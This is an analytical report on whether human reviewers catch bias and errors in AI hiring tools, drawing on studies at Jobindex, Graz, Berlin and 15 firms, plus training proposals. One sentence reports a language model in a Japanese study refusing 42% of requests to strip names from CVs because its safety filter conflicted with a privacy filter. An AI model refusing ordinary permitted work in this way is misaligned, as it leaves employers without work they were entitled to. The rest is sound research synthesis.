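An employer that tested only its tool would have approved the fair one, but German professionals would still have disfavoured Italians. Largely for this reason, Gaudeul and colleagues argue for overseeing the whole system instead of relying on individual reviewers. They propose testing the decisions that come out after human review, checking overrides for bias and giving reviewers feedback on their results. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*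 (2025), adds training and a workplace culture that gives priority to fairness.

The experiment did not test any of these measures, so it provides more evidence that the problem exists than that they would solve it. The researchers also acknowledge that oversight by an institution can fail if the institution's own norms are biased. For example, a company with an unstated preference for German applicants may see nothing wrong in its hiring figures.

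There is also a good argument for keeping individual reviewers. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the tools the same information about each applicant. Participants could not open a file, call a referee or question the applicant. This made the comparison fair, but it removed a human reviewer's main advantage, which is access to evidence the tool lacks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reviewers who check an output against other sources, such as the HR specialist who opens the leave record.

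The finding that oversight "did not prevent" discrimination also depends on the comparison. The researchers compared professionals who had the generic tool with professionals who had no tool. An employer that will use the tool anyway would want to know how the professionals' decisions compare with those of the tool alone. The professionals followed even its strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, so they probably chose far more women than the tool would have. But they did so by choosing almost at random, which is of little use to an employer.

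## Jobindex in Denmark: recruiters who partly corrected the tool

Recruiters at Jobindex, which owns Denmark's largest job portal, can ignore their tool's suggestions and search the whole CV database themselves, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment could only choose between two applicants. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies that the Jobindex recruiters worked on over 27 months from April 2023. The tool's top candidates included disproportionately few women, and recruiters who used the tool closed about half of that gap.

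### How the recruiters work

Employers pay Jobindex to find candidates for a vacancy. The tool compares the job advert with the CVs in the database, which held more than 160,000 (Kaya and Bogers, 2025, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*). It then gives the recruiter a list of 100 people. She can go through the list or skip it, and she can also search by keyword, job title, salary and other criteria. She then emails the candidates she has chosen and suggests that they apply. Jobindex tells recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy.

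The recruiter doesn't reject anyone at this stage. But someone she overlooks may never hear about the job, and has no decision to contest.

Recruiters used the list for 37,070 vacancies (63%) and skipped it for the other 21,695. Habit and distrust of AI had slowed adoption at first, according to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen.

### The parity ratio

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a parity ratio, women's selection rate divided by men's. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal, and a ratio below 1 means women's rate is lower.

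Suppose the database contains 600 men and 400 women, and recruiters contact 60 of the men (10%) and 28 of the women (7%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 7 / 10 = 0.7. To reach 1, recruiters would have to contact 40 women, still fewer than the 60 men. Under an American rule of thumb, which the researchers use as a guide, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The table gives the average ratio at each stage of the recruiters' work.

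| Candidates | Viewed in the results | CV opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's top candidates, without review | – | – | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates from the list | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list, candidates from later searches | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

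The 0.70 is the hypothetical ratio Jobindex would have got by automatically emailing the tool's top candidates, in the same numbers as the recruiters actually contacted. Recruiters who skipped the list did better, at 0.81, so full automation would probably have reduced women's chances.

Comparing results for the same vacancies is a better way to judge the human check. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the tool's top candidates and 0.85 among the people the recruiters contacted. In the example, those ratios correspond to about 28 and 34 women, when equality would require 40.

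Recruiters made some of this correction when choosing from the list. The candidates they took from it had a ratio of 0.79, so they did more than approve the tool's top names. But they found most of the people they contacted (about three quarters, judging from the ratios) through their own later searches, where the ratio was 0.88.

Searching alone did not improve the balance. When recruiters skipped the list, the candidates they viewed had a ratio of 0.69, about the same as the tool's top picks. The ratio rose to 0.81 only when they decided whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters choose more fairly when they examine candidates more closely, although they did not record the recruiters' reasons.

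### Whether the list improved the recruiters' own searches

Recruiters who used the list ended up with a better balance than those who skipped it (0.85 against 0.81), and their later searches were even more balanced. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts", perhaps because the list influenced those later searches.

There is some evidence that recruiters learn as they search. Bogers and Kaya (2021), in *An exploration of the information seeking behavior of recruiters*, watched five Jobindex recruiters at work before the tool existed, and two of them took new search terms from the CVs they found. If an advert asks for an "office manager" and a CV on the list says "administrative coordinator", a recruiter might search for that title too. Bogers, Kaya and Gäde (2025), in *From Queries to Candidates*, also found signs of such learning in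 the logs of nearly 18,000 search tasks.

However, the later searches could have found more women even if the recruiters learned nothing from the list. Suppose 30 men and 30 women would suit a vacancy, and the list contains 20 of the men and 10 of the women. A recruiter who has gone through the list has 10 suitable men and 20 suitable women left to find.

The recruiters also chose when to use the list, and the vacancies where they used it seem to differ from those where they skipped it. The tool's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. On this rough estimate, recruiters improved on the tool by 0.13 when they skipped the list and 0.14 when they used it. Most of the apparent benefit of seeing the list may therefore come from differences between the vacancies.

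This problem does not affect the comparison between the tool and the recruiters on the same vacancies. The evidence that recruiters partly corrected the tool is therefore stronger than the evidence that the tool helped the recruiters.

### Why these recruiters did not copy the tool

Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues usually followed biased recommendations. Several differences could explain why the Jobindex recruiters did not, but the study did not test any of them.

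The Jobindex recruiters could search for themselves, so they were not limited to the tool's candidates. The tool's list was also at least four times as long as they needed, so they couldn't simply approve it. The participants in the American experiment, by contrast, could finish the task by following the tool's ticks.

A ranked list can still influence which candidates recruiters consider. One recruiter told Kaya and Bogers about getting distracted at around the 20th CV. An HR manager at the company described starting at the top and stopping after 30 qualified candidates, although there could be as many on the next page. Jobindex's recruiters may have relied on the tool's ranking more than the gender figures show.

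Experience is another possible explanation. The five recruiters in the 2021 study had worked in recruitment for between 2.5 and 20 years, and many of their colleagues presumably had time to learn the tool's weaknesses. But Kaya and Bogers found that differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. That share would probably be larger if experience mattered much.

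The balance improved over the 27 months among recruiters who used the list, and the researchers suggest that these recruiters were learning how to work with it. Learning can't be the whole explanation, because the tool's recommendations for the same vacancies also became more balanced. Nobody retrained the tool during that time, so the CVs in the database or the vacancies had probably changed.

The recruiters were also probably not correcting a bias deliberately. In interviews with ten recruiters, Kaya and Bogers described a search for an IT manager in which the top results were all men. Some thought that such a list would simply reflect the search criteria. None considered whether they would be able to tell that a list was too skewed.

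### Hiding names and photos from reviewers

In September 2021, Jobindex removed names and photos from the summaries in recruiters' search results. It also stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender. The company wanted to prevent recruiters from taking these characteristics into account.

This may have helped, but the study began more than a year later and has no earlier figures for comparison. The recruiters' behaviour does not clearly support the idea either. The ratio rose most when they moved from summaries to fuller information about a candidate, which is when they were most likely to see clues to gender. They may have been trying to include more women, or may have found relevant experience that the summaries left out.

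Hiding names from reviewers does not remove a bias the tool has already learned. Kaya and Bogers think their tool may have learned to favour men from the choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. An employer that starts hiding names should also check which decisions its vendor used to train the tool.

CVs can also reveal gender or ethnicity in other ways, such as through hobbies, languages or membership of a women's network. Research on language models that screen CVs gives an idea of how much this matters:

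- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in a Japanese setting and found that all of them favoured women. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, while instructing the models to be neutral did almost nothing.
- *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added cultural clues to CVs without names and found that removing explicit personal details was not enough to make the models fair.

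These results are compatible, because it makes sense that removing the name works best when the rest of the CV contains few other clues to the applicant's identity. Human reviewers may notice different clues from the ones a model uses. The clues also depend on language. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) points out that most research on them uses English, in which grammatical gender plays a smaller part than in German. A German CV might describe the applicant as an "Ingenieurin", a female engineer.

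An employer can't delete every clue to a candidate's background without losing useful information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* gives the example of a robotics club, which may hint at background but also at an interest in technology. Employers should also test the software that removes the names. In the Japanese study, one model refused 42% of requests because the privacy filter conflicted with its safety filter.

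Jobindex's decision to stop collecting gender also made the results harder to monitor. For newer CVs, Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, using about 600,000 names from people who had stated their gender. Jobindex could have avoided this by continuing to collect gender but keeping it separate from recruiters' files.

### Independent search as part of a check

A recruiter who only approves or rejects the tool's suggestions can't find a good candidate whom the tool left out unless she also searches the applications herself. Suppose a hospital's tool does not recognise a foreign nursing qualification, so it ranks everyone who has it near the bottom. A recruiter who reads the top 50 applications will not see the problem, but she may find these nurses if she searches all the applications for the name of the qualification.

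The search has to be independent of the tool's scores. If the software sorts a recruiter's results by the same match score, the nurses will still be at the bottom. In 2021, Jobindex's recruiters used a conventional search engine that matched keywords and filters, and could add or remove terms to see how the results changed.

A recruiter who searches independently for the same job titles every time may keep missing people who describe their work differently, and a new recruiter may not know which words to use. Independent search also takes time, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that recruiters' busy periods explain some of the monthly swings in gender balance.

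Recruiters who used the list went through it before they searched, and the researchers did not test whether searching first would have worked better. An employer could find out by randomly assigning each vacancy to one order or the other and comparing the people whom recruiters contact. Random assignment would also prevent recruiters from choosing the method that suits each vacancy, a choice that makes the Jobindex comparison hard to interpret.

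### What the ratio does not measure

The ratio compares the women and men whom recruiters contacted with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. If many vacancies are for electricians and few women in the database have that training, the ratio will be low even if recruiters treat male and female electricians alike.

Many of the people Kaya and Bogers interviewed wanted to compare the share of women among the people contacted with their share among qualified candidates instead. One interviewee said that if 5 of 25 qualified candidates are women, it is normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman. This would be a better test of fair treatment, but someone would first have to decide who is qualified, and that decision could be biased.

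The different mix of occupations does not seem to explain the whole gap. Kaya and Bogers divided the vacancies and CVs into 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of them. In childcare, 64% of the CVs were women's, but the ratio was only 0.73. In executive management, 75% of the CVs were men's, and the ratio was 1.39, in women's favour. But the categories are broad, and Kaya and Bogers did not publish separate figures for recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it.

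Recruiters could reach a ratio of 1 by picking men and women at random in the right proportions, so a ratio of 1 would not mean that they had chosen the right people. The study did not measure how often the tool or the recruiters were wrong about a candidate, so it gives no catch rate or wrongful override rate.

The closest measure of quality is how many candidates responded positively to the recruiter's email. Vacancies with a better gender balance had very slightly higher response rates, but balance explained less than half a percent of the variation. This suggests that contacting more women did not make candidates less interested. Response rates are weak evidence of whether candidates were suitable, however, and the researchers did not observe who was eventually hired.

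The inferred genders are a smaller concern. In tests, the method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was rarely wrong when it did. The researchers found the same trends when they used only self-reported genders, although the analysis still recognised only men and women.

### The researchers' ties to Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers helped develop the tool they evaluated, and Kaya works for both Jobindex and the university. Bogers leads the university's part in the FairMatch project, which supported the study. The IT University of Copenhagen lists Jobindex as the project's lead partner and Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body, as the source of 1,242,000 kroner in funding. The partners planned to build the results into Jobindex's platform. The IT University of Copenhagen's *AI driven job matching has a bias problem* quotes Kaya, who saw "a huge potential for Jobindex' business".

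The company therefore had an interest in showing that its recruiters and its tool work well together. The paper does report that the tool alone would have produced the worst gender balance, which reflects badly on the company's product. According to NERDS, the paper appeared at FAccT 2026, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. But only Kaya had access to the data, so other researchers can't easily check whether the list helped or whether recruiters used it for different vacancies.

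## The Graz experiment: what reviewers should be told, taught and shown

Jobindex's recruiters could learn their tool's weaknesses over months of use, but an employer setting up a new checkpoint has to prepare people without that experience. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested short written instructions on 93 people at the University of Graz in Austria. A warning that the tool could make errors led participants to check more in some respects, but their choices were not clearly better. A reminder of their responsibility had no clear effect on their checking or their choices.

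### How the experiment worked

Most participants were psychology students, and only ten had HR experience. They played HR professionals filling two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The researchers had designed five of the ten to be better suited, so a perfect score was five.

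A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The front page showed only ratings and a few keywords, so participants could not find the errors there. They had to open an applicant's background page, which led to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. They could also read a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

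The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three instructions:

- General information explained how to use the dashboard.
- The error warning added a description of how the AI calculated its ratings. It said that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding.
- The responsibility reminder cited Article 22 of the GDPR, told participants that they were responsible for the decision and obliged to verify the ratings, and announced questions about their reasoning.

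Half of each group saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The software recorded how long participants spent on each level of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened.

### What the warning changed

The table gives the average for each group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that received only general information.

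| Measure | General information | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot transcripts opened, second task | 1.2 | 2.3* | 1.8 |
| Correct selections out of 5, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct selections out of 5, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
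| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The significant effects of the warning were moderate, between 0.55 and 0.67 standard deviations, and uneven. In the first task, the warned group opened more detailed pages but spent 121 seconds on the main background pages, compared with 234 seconds for the group with general information. The paper reports no significant overall difference in time for that task. In the second task, the clear increase was in attention to the chatbot transcripts, which had little to do with the planted errors.

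Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants. The correlation between detailed pages opened and correct selections was 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. This does not prove that the extra checking caused the better choices, since a careful person may both open more pages and judge applicants better.

Even if it did, the experiment was too small to show the benefit reliably. In the first task, the warning raised the number of detailed pages by 0.67 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.49 were causal, selections would improve by about 0.67 × 0.49 = 0.33 standard deviations. With around 30 people in each group, a study would detect an improvement of that size only about one time in four. The warned group was ahead by roughly this much in the first task, but slightly behind in the second. The tasks were also easy, and an average above four out of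 five left little room for improvement.

The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, but this doesn't show that they decided better. Two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so people who had opened more pages would naturally rate themselves higher.

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment by members of the same group, in which people who searched more again chose better. Neither a reminder of responsibility nor an explanation of the AI's shortcomings changed the strength of that link.

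### Why the responsibility reminder may have failed

Participants given the reminder agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR, but the software recorded no significant increase in checking. An employer that asks reviewers whether they take the task seriously could therefore get reassuring answers from people who check no more than before.

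Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people decide better when they must answer for how they decided than when they must answer for the result. That would favour asking reviewers to record what they examined. But the reminder had also told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning, so this suggestion only partly accounts for the findings. The researchers also point out that people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway, which may have made all three groups feel responsible. A reminder might have more effect in an office where nobody normally looks at a reviewer's work.

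Participants who saw a single percentage on the front page moved on from it sooner than those who saw more detail, but they checked about as much elsewhere and chose equally well. The paper's results therefore don't fully support its advice to avoid highly condensed scores.

### Practice with the tool's errors

Kupfer and colleagues think experiencing a tool's failures may influence people more than reading about them. The best evidence comes from experiments in Berlin where engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. Students could check its diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

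In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of those who had only been warned overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first.

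Learning through practice that the alarm could stay silent did not make students more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, about three quarters of the participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. The same laboratory had earlier found that practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful while the alarm was silent.

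Practice with undeserved flags may therefore not teach a supervisor to look for workers the tool should have flagged. Likewise, a recruiter who has practised only on overrated applicants may never look for the good ones at the bottom of the list.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether students who had seen a diagnostic aid fail would be less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. They told all 88 students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

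The effect also lasted as long as the researchers measured it. In the longer sessions, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early error and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking 97% of the necessary readings for two hours, compared with 92% among students who had seen no error. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit would last through six months of correct flags.

Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report afterwards what they had seen. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a problem for employers that rely on access logs to prove a review took place, because a reviewer can open the leave record, fail to take in the dates and still confirm the warning.

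HR reviewers often have to weigh mixed evidence, whereas the students in these experiments could check a diagnosis against gas readings that either contradicted it or didn't. The two papers also do not report how often practice with errors led students to reject correct advice, so they cannot be used to estimate the wrongful override rate. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the students who had seen the aid fail still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

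### Whether professionals need the same preparation

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that experienced recruiters need less training than students. In the study, 694 French professionals who screen applications compared two résumés for an HR manager's job, one of which clearly fitted the advert better. Without any recommendation, 36% ranked the weaker résumé first. That rose to 55% when an algorithm recommended it, but only to 40% when a human expert did, even though participants said they trusted the expert slightly more than the algorithm. Correct advice from the algorithm hardly changed the scores they gave.

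Among participants who received wrong advice from the algorithm, those with more recruitment experience were somewhat more likely to follow it. Some may have assumed that the software had noticed something they had missed. However, this was an online exercise with invented résumés, and bad choices harmed no one.

Other research is more favourable to experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their own work, and the few other studies with experts doing such tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. Professionals may be more careful when the decision matters to them, and an online panel cannot reproduce that condition.

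No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had recruiters or managers practise on a tool's errors and then measured how many they caught. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) is instead about how much control recruiters believe they have over generative AI. The Macquarie University study described in Recouvreur's *From bias to balance* (2026) gave HR professionals an AI designed to promote inclusion, so it changed the tool and not the reviewers' preparation. Wilson and colleagues tried an implicit association test, which gave people no practice with a tool's errors. The University of Washington credited that test with a 13% drop in bias, but on weak evidence. The EU's AI Act requires employers to assign oversight to trained people but does not specify what training works.

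### Whether explanations help

Vendors often show the reasons for a score beside it, hoping that reviewers will spot bad ones. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 members of the public. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. An AI recommended an answer each time and was wrong in six cases, labelling female professors as teachers or male teachers as professors.

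A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest also saw highlighted words, but ones that predict gender, such as "she", "husband" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models that gave the same recommendation in all 14 cases.

Participants without explanations got 59.5% of the answers right. Those who saw relevant words got 56.9%, and those who saw gendered words got 58.0%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Following the AI every time would have given 8 correct answers out of 14, or 57.1%, so people and AI together did about as well as the AI alone.

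The explanations did change which recommendations people overrode. Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw relevant words. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, the group shown gendered words also overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. If the AI called a woman a teacher, they were more likely to change the answer to professor whether or not she was one.

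This spread the errors more evenly. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors. Explanations that highlighted gendered words reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to about 10. An employer that measured only this gap would conclude that the explanations had helped reviewers find the AI's mistakes, when they had only redistributed the mistakes.

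Relevant words misled people in the opposite direction: participants who saw these words highlighted corrected fewer of the men whom the AI had wrongly called professors. Highlighting shows which words influenced the model, but not whether its answer was right. If a schoolteacher's biography mentions a research project, the word "research" looks like a good reason to call him a professor, even though he is not one.

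*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) finds the same problem across many studies and argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people verify the answer. The HR specialist in the warehouse has records to check the answer against, which participants in the biography experiment did not, but an accurate explanation could still mislead her. "Attendance: 70" correctly states why the tool flagged the worker, but she would know which record to open if the message were "Attendance compares clock-ins with the rota and does not include approved leave." No experiment described here has tested such a message, though it follows from Fok and Weld's argument.

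Examples may also work better than lists of factors. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations based on factors increased reliance on wrong advice, while examples of similar cases helped. At the warehouse, the screen could show two earlier attendance flags that turned out to be wrong, along with what the reviewer found in each.

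### A training exercise for reviewers

An employer could combine these findings in an exercise with 40 cases, 30 of which the tool got right. The other ten would include both undeserved flags and problems the tool missed, because practice with one kind of error may not carry over to the other. In the warehouse, a few workers would be flagged because of approved leave or a faulty scanner, and a few others would have clean scores because a friend had clocked in for them.

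Someone has to know the right answers, so the safest cases to use are old ones that HR has already investigated, with the names changed. In hiring, the seeded errors should be factual, like the unrecognised title in Graz.

For each case, the reviewer opens the records, writes down what they show and then confirms or overrides the output. It is harder to skip the reading when she has to write "leave approved, 3 to 10 March" than when she only has to click on a page. The trainer then goes through the wrong outputs she accepted and the correct ones she overrode. A reviewer who heard only about the errors she missed would learn that overriding is always the safe choice.

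The table shows how much of this rests on evidence.

| Part of the exercise | Status |
|---|---|
| Telling reviewers that the tool makes errors | Tested in simulated hiring; more checking on some measures, no clear improvement in decisions |
| Telling them which data the tool lacks | Inferred from the weak results of a general warning |
| Practising on wrong outputs of each kind | Tested on engineering students, not on recruiters or managers |
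| Feedback on missed errors | Part of the practice that Bahner and colleagues tested, but not tested separately |
| Feedback on wrongful overrides | Inferred, mainly from the biography experiment |
| Writing down what the record says | Inferred from the students who looked without seeing |
| A test before authorisation | Used in one experiment, but its effect is untested |
| Seeded cases in everyday work | Proposed by Kupfer and colleagues, untested |

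Reichenbach and colleagues admitted students to their experiment only after a 45-minute test of their ability to find and manage faults without the aid. HR could test reviewers the same way, by asking them to judge several files with no score on them. A reviewer who can't tell a good attendance record from a bad one unaided won't be able to correct a tool that gets it wrong.

A short test can identify poor reviewers, but it has too few cases to show that a reviewer who does well will reduce errors. Suppose a reviewer catches eight of the ten wrong outputs and changes none of the 30 correct ones. Her true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, and she could be wrongly overriding almost 10% of correct outputs over the long run. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 10% of correct outputs has to catch 90% of the tool's errors to offset the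 ones she adds. The employer can estimate average performance much more precisely by pooling results. Twenty reviewers would judge 600 correct outputs between them, enough to estimate their average wrongful override rate to within roughly two percentage points.

A quarter of the outputs in this exercise are wrong, which may be far more than at work, so reviewers should also learn the tool's actual error rate if the employer has measured it. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the researcher told online workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, so that a single mistake would not destroy their trust in it. The workers relied less on the AI when an HR evaluator could see how much they used it. A manager who counts how often reviewers agree with the tool may push them into overriding correct outputs to look independent. It is better to judge reviewers on the seeded cases,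 where the right answer is known.

People also look harder for errors during a test than in routine work. Kupfer and colleagues suggest deliberately programming errors into the tool and pointing them out when reviewers overlook them. This would measure the share of errors reviewers catch in routine work, but the employer has to keep the false cases away from real decisions. It should use invented people, tell reviewers in advance that such cases will appear, and remove the cases before anyone issues a warning or fills an interview place. Otherwise, an invented applicant could take a real applicant's place on the shortlist.

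An employer with enough reviewers could also test whether the exercise works. It could train a randomly chosen half of them first, give everyone the same seeded cases over the following months, and compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it wrongly changes.

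## Job tests in 15 firms: when managers' overrides made hiring worse

Training aims to make reviewers' overrides more accurate, but employers can also consider whether reviewers should override less often. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms whose managers could ignore the ratings from a job test. People hired by managers who overrode the ratings more often left sooner. The final version appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018, so the study predates the language models that many employers now use.

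### The test and its ratings

All 15 firms were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compare it to data entry, call-centre work and grading standardised tests. Turnover was high, with a median stay of 99 days among workers who had already left. The first several weeks were paid training.

Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. The test's vendor had built an algorithm by comparing earlier workers' answers with their later performance. It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

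The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could estimate its effect. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The ratings were therefore useful, but a 12-day difference is small enough that a manager could easily judge a particular applicant better than the test did.

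### How the researchers counted overrides

After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants. The researchers counted an override, which they call an exception, each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They divided the number of overrides by the maximum the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies.

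Suppose five greens, two reds and three yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. She has passed over three greens to hire the yellow, which counts as three overrides. She could have made at most 19 overrides, by hiring both reds (each ahead of five greens and two yellows) and one yellow (ahead of five greens). Her override rate is therefore 3 / 19, or 16%. The average in the study was 22%.

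The researchers compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Hires stayed in the job for 6% less time when the manager's override rate was one standard deviation, or about 10 percentage points, higher. If all of a firm's managers overrode the test as rarely as the lowest tenth, its hires would stay about 15% longer than if they all overrode it as often as the highest tenth. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average override rate, but by only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation above average.

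### Private knowledge, bias or error

A manager may hire a yellow over a green because she knows something the test missed, such as the applicant's three successful years in the same job elsewhere. She may also do it because she likes the applicant for a reason unrelated to the work, or because she misread the interview. If managers overrode the test only when they knew better, those who overrode it most would have the most useful knowledge, and their hires should have stayed longer. Their hires left sooner, so bias or error must have caused many of the overrides, unless something else explains the pattern.

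The table lists the main alternatives and how the researchers tested them.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greens had turned the job down, so hiring a yellow was not really an override | Look only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires | Frequent overriders still had worse results |
| The greens who applied that month were unusually weak | Compare people hired as overrides with higher-rated applicants from the same group whom managers hired in a later month | Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen first, which could be chance; passed-over greens and yellows stayed 14% and 12% longer than the reds chosen first |
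| Managers accepted shorter stays to get faster workers | Compare output per hour for 62,427 workers in six firms | No sign that overrides raised output |

The first two tests leave some doubt. A manager with 20 green applicants for 20 jobs has to hire a yellow applicant if one green declines, and the researchers could not see job offers, so they could not tell such a hire from an override. The second test includes only passed-over applicants whom a manager eventually hired, and they may have been the best of those passed over. The output test leaves less doubt, because it rules out all but a very small gain in speed.

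The inference also applies to managers' overrides as a whole, so a manager who makes ten may still be right about four of them. Every manager in the study had some freedom to override, so the results don't show that banning overrides would have been best, but they show that a manager's confidence in her own judgment was a poor reason to set the rating aside. These HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

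### Better AI and less careful recruiters

The firms' managers often overrode a useful test, but recruiters can also go wrong by trusting a good tool too much. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment on this second mistake, in which 181 freelance recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview.

The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an OECD maths test, so each decision had a known right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate their tool was. They all practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the results come from the other 32.

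Dell'Acqua explains the risk with a simple model in which a recruiter weighs the effort of checking against the chance that the tool is wrong. If she thinks checking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 20%, she will check the tool that is 75% accurate and accept the answers of the one that is 85% accurate. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so she makes no mistakes with the worse tool and is wrong 15% of the time with the better one.

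| Tool | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% tool, but about as much as those with no tool. The worse tool seems to have made recruiters more careful, while the better one had little effect on how careful they were. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open more information.

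The effect on accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The paper's claim that better AI led to worse decisions is based on a second measure, which gives more credit for correct answers when the recruiter was confident in them. On that ten-point scale, recruiters with the 75% tool scored 7.4 and those with the 85% tool scored 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

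Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. The better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who used it lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In his view, they relied on it too little. The published averages imply that, out of every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of the tool's 15 errors (roughly 50%) and wrongly overrode about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations (roughly 20%). These estimates are rough, because the same arithmetic implies that recruiters using the tool that was 75% accurate caught about 95% of its errors, which is implausible.

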